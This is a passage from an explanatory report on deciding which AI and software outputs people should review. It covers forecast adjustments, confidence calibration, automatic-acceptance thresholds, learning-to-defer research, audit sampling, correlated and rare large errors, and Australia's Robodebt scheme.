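Cost is a stronger reason to set a minimum size for changes. Small errors near the best order cost little. Ordering 20 coats too few raises the retailer's expected loss by only about £13, while ordering 200 too few raises it by about £1,470. Even a correct change of 20 coats is therefore not worth a 15-minute discussion by one manager, which costs £15 at £60 an hour. But the minimum saves that time only if it prevents the discussion, and a manager may spend 15 minutes deciding on a small change before finding that the system won't accept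 it. It therefore makes more sense to discuss a forecast only when someone has specific information that the software lacks.

### Later tests

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes to the forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while reductions, especially large ones, typically helped. A correction for bias also worked again.

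The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software didn't have. Forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This counts against the usual argument for human review, which is that people know about events the software doesn't, such as upcoming promotions.

Companies differ widely around this average. Fahimnia and colleagues review research on a pharmaceutical company where human changes improved both forecasts and stock levels. The studies they review conflict on promotions. In one, managers' changes were often too large, while in another, people's forecasts were too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. When participants in the latter study received a statistical forecast that already included the effects of promotions, their bias almost disappeared and their random error fell by 20%. Software that accounts for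 promotions can therefore remove one of the main reasons for changing its forecasts.

The old results may also overstate how much people would help today, because the four companies' software was poor. Modern forecasts leave less room for improvement, so a company that upgrades its software should measure FVA again rather than assume that its planners still help.

### Distrust after seeing a mistake

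People may also change forecasts because they don't trust the software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how seeing an algorithm make errors affects that trust. In the main version of the experiment, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay.

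Across five studies with about 2,400 participants, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. If accountants react the same way, showing them a long list of the software's errors could lead them to override good forecasts, unless the list also includes their own.

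People are more willing to use a model's forecasts when they can adjust them slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports a study in which 288 people chose whether to use a model's forecasts of students' test scores. Only 32% of those who couldn't change the forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. They moved the forecasts by less than five percentiles on average, and they predicted more accurately than the group that couldn't make changes. The option to adjust helped mainly by persuading people to accept the model.

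Such a cap seems to conflict with the finding that large changes help most. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no information that the model lacked, so a large change was nearly always a bad idea. A planner who has just heard that a customer is closing twenty shops does have such information. A company could allow small changes and require a written reason for large ones. This may also improve its records of why forecasts were changed, since none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed recorded reasons effectively.

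Distrust isn't universal, however. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise their figure. They moved about 65% of the way towards the recommendation when it came from a company's AI, and about 55% when it came from a human expert. The margins of error overlap widely, so this isn't clear evidence that they preferred AI, but it doesn't suggest aversion either. The forecasters in the 2006 working paper also tended to give the software's figure too much weight, even though they changed so many of its forecasts, so a department can make frequent changes and still stay too close to a poor forecast.

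### Language models and earnings forecasts

Most of the evidence so far concerns older statistical software. For language models, the most direct comparisons involve company earnings, because financial analysts publish forecasts that researchers can check later.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (October 2026) reports that the strongest models beat the median analyst on about 40% to 43% of earnings announcements and the best analyst on 22% to 25%. On average, the models' forecasts were close to the middle of the analysts' range, but only 41% of individual forecasts fell inside it. A company that reviewed every forecast outside the range would therefore review 59% of the forecasts, including some that would be better than the analysts'.

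*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate after they adopted AI. The researchers tested whether limited attention explained the decline, for example by looking separately at analysts who revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. If limited attention was the cause, AI gave analysts more material than they had time to weigh, and asking them to review AI forecasts as well could make the problem worse.

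Other research is more favourable to combining people and AI. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which an AI analyst beat most human analysts, but people still added a lot in cases that needed knowledge of a particular company, such as when it was in financial distress. Working together, people and AI made far fewer extreme errors, which are usually the most costly. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) also reports better stock predictions when people gave the models a clear analytical structure and repeatedly checked their work. Because both changes were made at once, the checking may not explain all of the improvement.

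By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining the best human's predictions about new ventures with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers combined the predictions after they were made, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a person reviewed the model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also several generations old.

A language model can also do the planner's job of adjusting a statistical forecast. The AI agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has to support each change with evidence. A reviewer could then check the evidence for a particular change, such as one made for a promotion, instead of debating the whole forecast, which should take less time. The company would still have to compare accuracy before and after the agent's changes, as it would for a person's.

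Few of these studies measure what the review costs. *Phorecaster365* only lists review time among the things a future pilot should measure. Fildes and Goodwin report that the pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. At an illustrative £50 an hour, that is £4,000 a month, or about £19 for each of the 213 products in the data, and less if the meetings covered other products too. Nobody calculated whether the changes saved that much. The company could have estimated the savings from its old forecasts, its sales records, and the costs of a missed sale and a surplus box of medicine.

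## Choosing which items a person checks

If the pharmaceutical company had spread its 80 hours of forecast meetings evenly over 213 products, each would have received about 23 minutes, regardless of how much a bad forecast would cost. Reviewers of AI output face the same problem when they don't have time to check every item worth checking. The break-even formula shows whether a review is worth its cost, but not which reviews to do first.

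### Loss prevented per minute

Reviewers prevent the most loss in a limited time if they start with the items where each minute of checking prevents the most:

> loss prevented per minute = chance of an error × detection rate × loss per error ÷ minutes needed

In this illustrative example, the reviewer catches every error:

| Item | Confidence score | Chance of an error | Loss per error | Minutes | Expected loss | Loss prevented per minute |
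| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expense claim | 90% | 10% | $200 | 5 | $20 | $4 |
| Supplier invoice | 95% | 5% | $1,000 | 2 | $50 | $25 |
| Tax filing | 99% | 1% | $50,000 | 20 | $500 | $25 |

A reviewer who starts with the lowest confidence score picks the expense claim, which is the worst use of the time. The invoice and the tax filing tie, although the invoice is five times as likely to be wrong. A difference in detection rates would break the tie. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors in invoices but only half of those in tax filings, checking the invoice prevents $22.50 in losses per minute and checking the filing prevents $12.50.

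The ranking can lead to a poor choice when single items take up much of the available time. With only 20 minutes, a reviewer who starts with the invoice can't finish the tax filing. Checking the invoice and the claim prevents at most $70 of expected loss, while checking the filing alone would have prevented $500. When there are hundreds of short items, the few minutes left over at the end hardly matter.

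An organisation can judge whether it has enough reviewers by looking at the items nobody gets to. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and checking the best of these items would prevent $4 in losses a minute. Another hour of review would then cost $60 and prevent up to $240 in losses. If checking the best remaining items would prevent only 50 cents in losses a minute, the reviewers should stop even if they have time left.

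### Testing a confidence score

The chance of an error usually comes from the AI's confidence score, so the ranking is only as good as that score's calibration. To test it, an organisation can take a random sample of outputs, establish the right answers, and compare the scores with the results. Here is an illustrative sample of 1,000:

| Confidence score | Outputs | Average score | Share that were right | Gap |
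| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95–100% | 700 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 80–95% | 200 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Below 80% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

A chart of the third column against the fourth is a *reliability diagram*. The average gap, weighted by the number of outputs, is the *expected calibration error*, which is 4.6 points here.

The smallest gap in the table may be the most expensive. In the earlier example, where a review cost $40, the break-even error rate was 2.5%. The scores in the top band imply an error rate of 2%, so the organisation accepts all 700 outputs without review. The actual rate is 5%, so reviewing each output would have cost $40 and prevented an average of $80 in losses. The organisation loses a net $28,000 by trusting the scores.

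Lonkar warns that the expected calibration error depends on where the bands begin and end, and that it can hide problems in particular groups. Scores might be too high for handwritten receipts and too low for printed invoices, yet look accurate overall. He therefore wants each document category and severity level tested separately. He also recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The test should use the same unit as the decision, because an AI may have justifiably high confidence scores for every digit in an amount and still put the amount in the wrong column.

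A useful score has to separate right outputs from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. If 74% of outputs are right and the software gives every output a score of 74%, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use them to tell which outputs to review. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

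In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026), of the software company Perfios, tested both properties on invoices read by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. A separate model that also considered factors such as scan legibility reached 0.93 on 267 test fields, but its expected calibration error was 20 points. Kumar then recalibrated the scores, using outputs with known answers to work out how often outputs with each score were right. This cut the error to 3 points and left the AUROC almost unchanged. Recalibration mostly keeps the scores in the same order, so it can do little to improve a score that does a poor job of separating right outputs from wrong ones.

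An organisation should probably plan for several hundred labelled examples to recalibrate the scores for a new type of document. Kumar suggests that about 165 are enough, based on a test that split 828 receipts into five parts. But such a test normally uses four parts for calibration and one for testing, which would mean about 660 examples for calibration.

One of Kumar's headline results can't be right as stated. The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when the system automatically accepts 80% of the fields. But GPT-4o read only about 73% of the fields correctly, so even with perfect ranking, the accepted 80% would include some errors, and accuracy couldn't exceed 92%. The paper's summary gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is smaller. A buyer can apply the same test to any supplier's claim. Unless the system also corrects outputs, the share of outputs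 it accepts multiplied by the accuracy of those outputs can't exceed the share of all outputs that were right.

### How many outputs to accept automatically

A lower threshold lets the organisation accept more outputs without review, but more of them will be wrong. In September 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, measured this trade-off in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, to read fields from three public sets of documents.

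The models' own confidence scores were nearly useless, and so was agreement between repeated runs. Jin and colleagues built a better score from the legibility of the text, its position on the page, simple rules and the answer of a second model. They then chose the threshold with a statistical procedure that keeps the error rate among accepted fields below a set limit, with high confidence. The table shows the share of fields that the system could accept:

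| Documents | Model's own score, 10% limit (better of two models) | New score, 5% limit | New score, 10% limit | New score, 20% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 7.0% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 2.9% | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Even the 5% limit would be too loose for many payments. The models read only 52% to 64% of the fields correctly, so a more accurate model should allow more automatic acceptance under the same limit.

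The limits apply to the average error rate across all accepted fields, and the last fields accepted have a much higher error rate than that average. For real invoices, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increases the share of fields accepted by 21.3 percentage points, and raising it again to 20% adds another 17.1 points. If the error rate was exactly at the limit each time, about 17% of the first group of additional fields and about half of the second were wrong. An organisation that wants the lowest total cost should therefore compare the break-even error rate with the error rate of fields just above the threshold, because an acceptable average can include a group of fields that a person should have checked.

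### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

Some outputs answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a payment is a duplicate. The AI gives a probability that the answer is yes, so the system can safely act on both very high and very low probabilities. Muric and Minton (January 2026) therefore use two thresholds in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The system answers no below the lower threshold and yes above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

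One study simulated 10,000 cases with most scores near 0 or 1 and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, running each pair 100 times. It judged the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines two shares. For duplicate payments, these would be the share of flagged payments that are duplicates and the share of duplicates that the system finds. The best pair of thresholds reached an F1 of about 0.93 with people reviewing 20% of the cases. The study's score distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review.

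A small amount of review sharply reduced false alarms relative to correct flags, but finding more of the missed cases took more work. Each further increase in review helped less because the most uncertain cases had already gone to a person.

Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration and reviewers who never make mistakes, so real results would probably be worse. They also applied the method to their own company's record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. But they had no correct answers for those cases and calculated the F1 from the system's confidence scores, so a badly overconfident system would get an even higher F1.

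If the aim is only to get as many answers right as possible, reviewers should take the cases with scores closest to 50%. Muric and Minton note that different error costs would change this but don't work out how. Suppose a review costs $40 and always gets the right answer, paying a duplicate loses $2,000, and wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs $100 in delay and apologies. Letting a payment through without review costs more than $40 on average if the chance of a duplicate is above 2%. Blocking it without review costs more than $40 on average if that chance is below 60%. A person should therefore review payments with scores between 2% and 60%. That includes a payment with a 5% chance of being a duplicate but not one with a 65% chance, even though 65% is closer to 50%.

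### Limits on errors and on reviewers' time

An organisation may also have a maximum error rate that it will tolerate and a maximum number of reviews that its staff can do. Lonkar combines these in one problem. The organisation chooses the threshold that minimises

> loss from errors in accepted outputs + loss from errors left after review + λ × cost of review

where λ is the weight it gives to review effort, and is 1 if everything is in money. The threshold must also keep each type of critical error below its limit and the number of reviews within capacity.

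For an illustration, take 1,000 outputs containing 40 errors, with the $40 review, an 80% detection rate and a $2,000 loss per error:

| Accept automatically if the score is at least | Outputs reviewed | Error rate among accepted outputs | Errors left in total | Loss plus review cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50 | 2.6% | 28 | $58,000 |
| 95% | 200 | 1.0% | 14.4 | $36,800 |
| 99% | 500 | 0.4% | 9.6 | $39,200 |

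If cost is the only concern, the organisation should choose the 95% threshold. If it allows no more than 0.5% of accepted outputs to be wrong, it has to choose 99% and pay $2,400 more. If its staff can also do only 300 reviews, no threshold in the table meets both limits. Lonkar says the system then doesn't qualify for automatic acceptance under that policy. The organisation can hire reviewers or use the AI for a narrower range of documents, but it must not relax the error limit after seeing the test results.

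The error rates in the table are treated as known. Lonkar applies each limit to the upper confidence bound instead of the measured rate, which is much stricter. Two errors in a sample of 500 accepted outputs are compatible with a true rate of about 1.25%, so that sample is not enough to show that the 99% threshold meets the 0.5% limit. He also notes that raising the threshold always reduces the share of outputs accepted but doesn't always reduce their error rate. If the AI is most confident about a supplier whose invoices it always misreads, a higher threshold makes those invoices a larger share of the accepted outputs.

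A monthly limit on reviews doesn't prevent queues on busy days. In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published a rule that takes the current queue into account. In their model, reviewers are always right, and the AI should defer a case when

> chance that the AI is right < 1 − (cost of review + cost of the extra delay) ÷ loss per error

With the $40 review, a $2,000 loss and no queue, the threshold is 98%. If there is a backlog and adding one more case would cause $60 of delay, the threshold falls to 95%. A bookkeeping department would therefore accept some outputs at year-end that it would have reviewed in August. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions with Qwen models, so its value in finance is unproven.

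### Systems that learn when to defer

A threshold on the AI's score doesn't account for how well the reviewer handles a particular kind of case. *Learning to defer* trains a system on past decisions to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of correctly deciding whether building work is a repair, and a junior accountant has a 60% chance. Sending the case to the junior would make an error more likely, even though the AI's score is low. For a smudged receipt, the AI might have a 95% chance of being right and the junior a 99% chance, so sending it to the junior would help if the gain is worth the junior's time.

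Researchers have studied how to choose which items a person checks since at least 2018, but most assume that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists that suggests otherwise. The share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system uses reviewers' recent results to send fewer cases to those whose accuracy is falling. It beat the standard method in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers in those tests were simulated.

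Simulated reviewers are common in this field. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) is closer to finance because it divides suspected fraud cases among several reviewers with limited time, but their decisions are also simulated. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that works with any model and any reviewers without special training.

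An accountancy practice would struggle to use most of this research today because it would need to know how often each reviewer is right on each kind of case. Review logs like the bookkeeping ones described earlier don't record the right answers. Setting a separate threshold for each document type, based on its measured detection rate, would probably bring much of the benefit.

### Selecting by amount

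Auditors also have to decide which items to check, and they often start with the largest. They may test every item above a certain amount and sample the rest. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they select individual pounds rather than invoices, and check the invoice that contains each selected pound. A £5,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as a £500 one.

Suppose a company has recorded £4 million of purchase invoices, and the auditor will tolerate no more than £100,000 of overstatement. The auditor wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors. As in the rule for clean samples, the auditor divides by 3, so £100,000 becomes an interval of £33,333. Selecting one pound from each interval makes 120 selections. If the random starting point is pound 12,000, the auditor checks the invoices containing pounds 12,000, 45,333, 78,666 and so on. Every invoice of at least £33,333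 is certain to be selected. If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is below £100,000.

Suppose one selected invoice is in the books at £1,000 but should be £600. It is overstated by 40%, and it represents an interval of £33,333, so the auditor's best estimate of the overstatement in the whole ledger is £13,333. The upper limit rises to about £123,000. That is more than the auditor can tolerate, so the auditor has to do more testing or ask the company to investigate.

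Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the AI reads £12,500 as £1,250, the invoice is a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be at its true amount. An invoice that the AI left out cannot be selected. To find these errors, someone has to start from another record, such as bank payments or suppliers' statements, and trace a sample of its items into the books.

Amount is also only a rough substitute for loss prevented per minute of review. The two give the same ranking if loss is proportional to amount and every item has the same chance of an error, detection rate and review time. Ranking by amount puts a £30,000 rent payment that is identical every month above a £900 handwritten invoice from a new supplier, although a reviewer could probably prevent more loss by checking the invoice.

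### Sampling what the AI handled alone

All these methods leave some outputs unchecked, and an organisation that never looks at them can't find out if they start going wrong. Saketos and colleagues describe how this can happen even in a system that keeps learning. If the AI is right 90% of the time at a certain confidence level, there is a 59% chance that the first five cases a person reviews at that level are all right. A system that relies only on those five cases will estimate the AI's accuracy at that level as 100%, accept every later case without review and receive no more corrections.

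Saketos and colleagues have the system use a cautious lower estimate of the AI's accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. But they assume the accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. A software update may change it, so someone still has to check a random sample of the outputs the AI handled alone.

The sample can include a larger share of the riskier outputs. Suppose the AI accepts 8,000 outputs in a month, of which 2,000 have scores just above the threshold. The organisation checks 100 of those and finds four errors, then checks 60 of the other 6,000 and finds none. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 2.5% (4 ÷ 160), which is too high because riskier outputs are over-represented. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the 8,000 outputs gives 1%.

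Most of these checks would rank very low by loss prevented per minute. They are useful mainly for showing whether the threshold is still right. Jin and colleagues also use them to get labelled examples for keeping the score up to date. A fall in the average confidence score or a burst of unfamiliar invoice layouts is a good reason to enlarge the sample, but according to Lonkar, such signs can't establish the error rate without labelled examples.

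### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation compares several ways of choosing cases for review before US states pay food benefits. It uses real errors that government auditors found in 2024, which were not made by AI. Most were mistakes by caseworkers, such as mistyped wages, or by applicants, such as unreported income.

One method gives each case a *risk score*, which uses facts such as income and household size to predict how likely the case is to contain an error. Reviewers start with the riskiest cases but have to search each one for errors. In the second method, an AI reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies. The third method combines the two. Reviewers first check the flagged discrepancies, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest of the cases that have no flags.

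Chohlas-Wood did not test an AI system, but generated the flags by assuming that an AI would find 80% of the errors visible in a file. The other assumptions are the ones described earlier, including that checking a flag takes five minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, and that a general check takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time.

The aim was to bring each state's *payment error rate*, the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, below 6%. Of the 27 places that started at or above 6% (26 states and Washington, DC), risk scores alone were enough in 25, AI flags alone in 19 and the two combined in 26. In the 25 places where risk scores were enough both alone and combined with AI flags, using them alone cost about seven times as much at the median. These costs cover only reviewers' time, not building the AI.

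The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combination |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 7 times |
| General checks succeed 90% of the time | 2.5 times |
| Risk scores show exactly which cases contain errors | 3 times |
| General checks take 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| General checks take 20 minutes | 14 times |

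As the third row shows, even reviewers who knew exactly which cases contained errors would need three times as much paid time without flags as with them, because they would still have to find the errors within each case. Much of the saving from flags therefore comes from making each correction faster.

Chohlas-Wood never separately varied the share of flags that mark real errors, which is probably the assumption that matters most for an untested AI. If that share were 20% instead of 80%, correcting an error would take 31 minutes of checking flags instead of 7.8, and the advantage over a general search could disappear.

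The 6% target comes from a 2025 federal law. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of their food-benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. Suppose a state pays out $2 billion a year, with $122 million of it in error, a rate of 6.1%. If it corrects slightly more than $2 million of errors, it avoids a $100 million bill, so each dollar corrected saves the state about $50. A state at 5.9% would not save this money by correcting the same errors, because it is already below the threshold.

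The value of catching one error therefore depends on how many others the state catches, which the ranking by loss per minute doesn't take into account. In theory, a single $100 correction could be worth $100 million if it brought the state's official error rate below 6%. The government estimates that rate from a random sample of cases, so a state can't tell in advance which correction would do this. Each correction makes it slightly more likely that the estimate will be below 6%, and a state close to that threshold has good reason to keep reviewing until it has some margin. It has less reason to correct small mistakes, because errors of $56 or less didn't count towards the 2024 rate, even when the money mattered to the household.

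## Repeated errors, rare large losses and costs borne by others

Ranking reviews by expected loss gives a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same priority as a certain loss of $50,000, even though a firm that could easily absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. Estimates of expected loss are also unreliable when the largest losses are too rare to appear in a firm's records, and they may leave out losses borne by others.

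### One misread rule in 10,000 files

Suppose two firms each use AI to process 10,000 files a year, and every wrong file costs $500 (all figures illustrative). At Firm A, each file independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. At Firm B, the AI normally makes no mistakes, but each year it has a 1% chance of misreading a rule and getting every file wrong. Both firms have an expected loss of $50,000 a year.

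Firm A will have about 100 wrong files a year and will lose between $40,000 and $60,000 in 95 years out of 100. Firm B will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 million in the remaining year.

If a review costs $40 and catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 10%. The average error rate is 1%, so by that measure neither firm should review anything. This is right for Firm A, where checking five files costs $200 and prevents $20 of losses. But if Firm B's files are all wrong, a reviewer who checks five of them has only a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of missing the error in all five. As long as the firm fixes the faulty rule before it uses the files, those five checks prevent almost the whole expected loss of $50,000, about 2,500 times as much as at Firm A.

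Firm B's first check prevents $40,000 of expected loss, the second $8,000, the third $1,600, the fourth $320 and the fifth $64. A sixth would prevent less than $13, so at $40 a review the firm should make exactly five checks. Deming's all-or-none rule doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the result for one file doesn't help predict the result for the next.

The 0.03% also depends on each check having an independent 80% chance of catching the error. If the 80% instead means that four reviewers in five know the rule, a reviewer who doesn't know it will approve all five files. The sample then prevents $40,000 of expected loss however many files that person checks. To prevent more, the firm needs a second reviewer with different training.

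A small random sample is also much less likely to reveal the error if the misread rule applies to few files. If it applies to 5% of them, five random checks will reveal the error only 18% of the time, and the firm would need 74 checks for a 95% chance. Checking five files to which the rule applies is cheaper.

The timing of checks also matters. Firm B processes about 192 files a week, so a misread rule costs it $96,000 for every week it goes unnoticed. Five checks a week would cost $10,400 a year. If the firm made only five checks, all in December, most of the losses could already have occurred.

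### A second opinion with the same mistake

When two AIs tend to make the same errors, the second catches fewer of them than its accuracy suggests. *Anchor and Check* (2026) tests a system that accepts an answer only if a model gives it in response to two different prompts and another model agrees. The system accepted 70.1% of items, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all items. It sent most errors to a person but accepted 16% of them.

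If each of the three answers were wrong 23.6% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong on only 1.3% of items, and they would not always give the same wrong answer. In the tests, 3.8% of all items were wrong but still accepted. Repetition helped less than variety, since a rival method that required ten samples to agree accepted slightly fewer items (67.6%) and a larger share of those were wrong (6.3%).

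Simulations of human review often assume independence too. In the food-benefit simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes that reviewers correct each flagged error independently of the others. If a whole office misunderstands an income rule, the average success rate could stay the same, but results would vary much more from year to year, and one bad year could push a state over the 6% threshold.

### Losses too rare to appear in the records

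Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100 per error, but a firm that averages the losses from 200 recorded errors cannot get an estimate near that figure. There is an 82% chance that all 200 errors cost $100, which would make the estimate $100. If one of them cost $1 million, the estimate would be about $5,100.

With the $40 review, the break-even error rate is 50% if an error costs $100, but only 1% if it costs $5,100. The correct rate is about 4.5%. Expensive errors are so rare that the firm would need to record about 3,000 errors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The average cost of GPT-5's tax errors was uncertain for the same reason.

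It is better to estimate the frequency and size of large losses separately. Contract values and payment limits show how much a single error could cost, and an audit of high-value items shows how often such errors happen.

Two common measures describe the losses that an average conceals. *Value at risk* is the loss that a firm won't exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the cases beyond that point, here the worst 5% of years. For the two firms with 10,000 files:

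| Measure | Firm A (independent errors) | Firm B (shared error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 95% value at risk | About $58,000 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | About $60,000 | $1 million |

Firm B looks perfectly safe when measured by value at risk, because its disaster happens less than one year in 20. Expected shortfall includes the disaster, but only if the firm already knows that the yearly chance is 1%. Ten years without a disaster are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 26%, which would mean an expected loss of $1.3 million a year.

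A loss limit works even if nobody knows how likely a large error is. If the software can't pay more than $50,000 without a person's approval, the $1 million error costs at most $50,000 unless someone approves the payment, and the average loss per error falls from $1,100 to $150. That limit wouldn't help Firm B, whose errors cost $500 each. Firm B needs a limit on its total loss, which it could set by releasing 200 files and checking five of them before releasing the rest.

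### Acceptance gates

A good average score can also hide a dangerous type of error. Lonkar illustrates this with an invented bank statement that shows a company paying 480,000 rupees in wages. If the software drops the minus sign, every digit is still right, so its score for reading characters barely changes. But the software now counts the payment as a receipt, which makes the calculated balance 960,000 rupees too high.

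Lonkar's remedy is for the organisation to set an *acceptance gate*, or maximum error rate, for each critical type of error, such as wrong amounts, signs, account identifiers, currencies or reporting periods. The AI qualifies for automatic acceptance only if its average score is high enough and it passes every gate, so a high score for dates can't make up for wrong signs. As with Lonkar's other error limits, the AI passes a gate only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is no higher than the maximum.

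Here is an illustrative test of two systems on 3,000 amounts each:

| | System 1 | System 2 | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 98% | 96% | At least 95% |
| Sign errors found | 3 | 0 | – |
| Upper bound on sign errors | 0.26% | 0.10% | At most 0.10% |
| Qualifies | No | Yes | – |

System 1 has the better average but fails. The organisation can still use it if people check the signs.

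Software can also check each document for such errors. On the hypothetical statement, a rule that recalculates the running balance would reveal the missing minus sign, and the system would block the entry until a person had dealt with it. Lonkar warns that a failed check shows only that the figures disagree, because the mistake may be in the original document.

### What a strict limit costs

A hard limit on errors can make an organisation spend far more on review than the review saves. Suppose an organisation processes 100,000 invoices and allows sign errors on no more than 0.10% of them. Its AI makes sign errors on 0.12%, so people have to review every invoice, at a cost of $4 million. If each error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 80%, the reviews prevent $192,000 of losses. If the AI had made 30 fewer errors, a rate of 0.09%, the organisation would have reviewed nothing and accepted losses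 of $180,000, only $60,000 less than the unreviewed errors at 0.12% would cost.

This objection is serious if the organisation knows that a sign error costs $2,000. Gates are meant for errors whose cost nobody can estimate well, perhaps because the worst one hasn't happened yet. The organisation can still calculate the break-even cost its limit implies. At an error rate of 0.12%, reviewing every invoice breaks even only if a sign error costs about $42,000 on average. The limit is too strict if managers find that figure absurd, but it may be reasonable if they think one wrong sign could send millions to the wrong account.

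An organisation also doesn't have to review everything by hand after a failed gate. Recalculating balances costs almost nothing and could bring the error rate below the limit. But the organisation should choose both the limit and this remedy before the test.

### Robodebt

In the discussion so far, the organisation that saves money on review also pays for the errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government saved the money and welfare recipients paid for the errors. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not AI. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described it as a rigid system of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme is therefore not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, but an organisation that uses AI could face the same incentives.

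The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread the tax office's figure for each person evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax office would record A$26,000 for the year. The software would average this over 26 fortnights, so the person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. It would then calculate a debt, even though the yearly total and the fortnightly reports were both right.

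Officials had matched the same kinds of data before, but compliance officers used to check the most suspicious files by hand, about 20,000 a year. In November 2016, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the responsible minister announced that the new system was starting 20,000 cases a week. Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Royal Commission considered removing human intervention a key factor.

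In practice, the government had left the checking to the recipients. They had to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and if they didn't, the system treated the debt as real. The government then took the money from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, Beach (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 for each person who paid. False debts brought in money, so the loss per error in the department's accounts was negative while the scheme lasted. Under the break-even rule, a department that counts only its own budget should never pay anyone to look for false debts.

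Robodebt was also a shared error, so a reviewer who compared a handful of the debts with payslips would very probably have found the flaw. Government lawyers and policy staff had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and one of them noted that the debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was calculated would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. More reviewers would have achieved little unless someone had the power and the will to stop the scheme.

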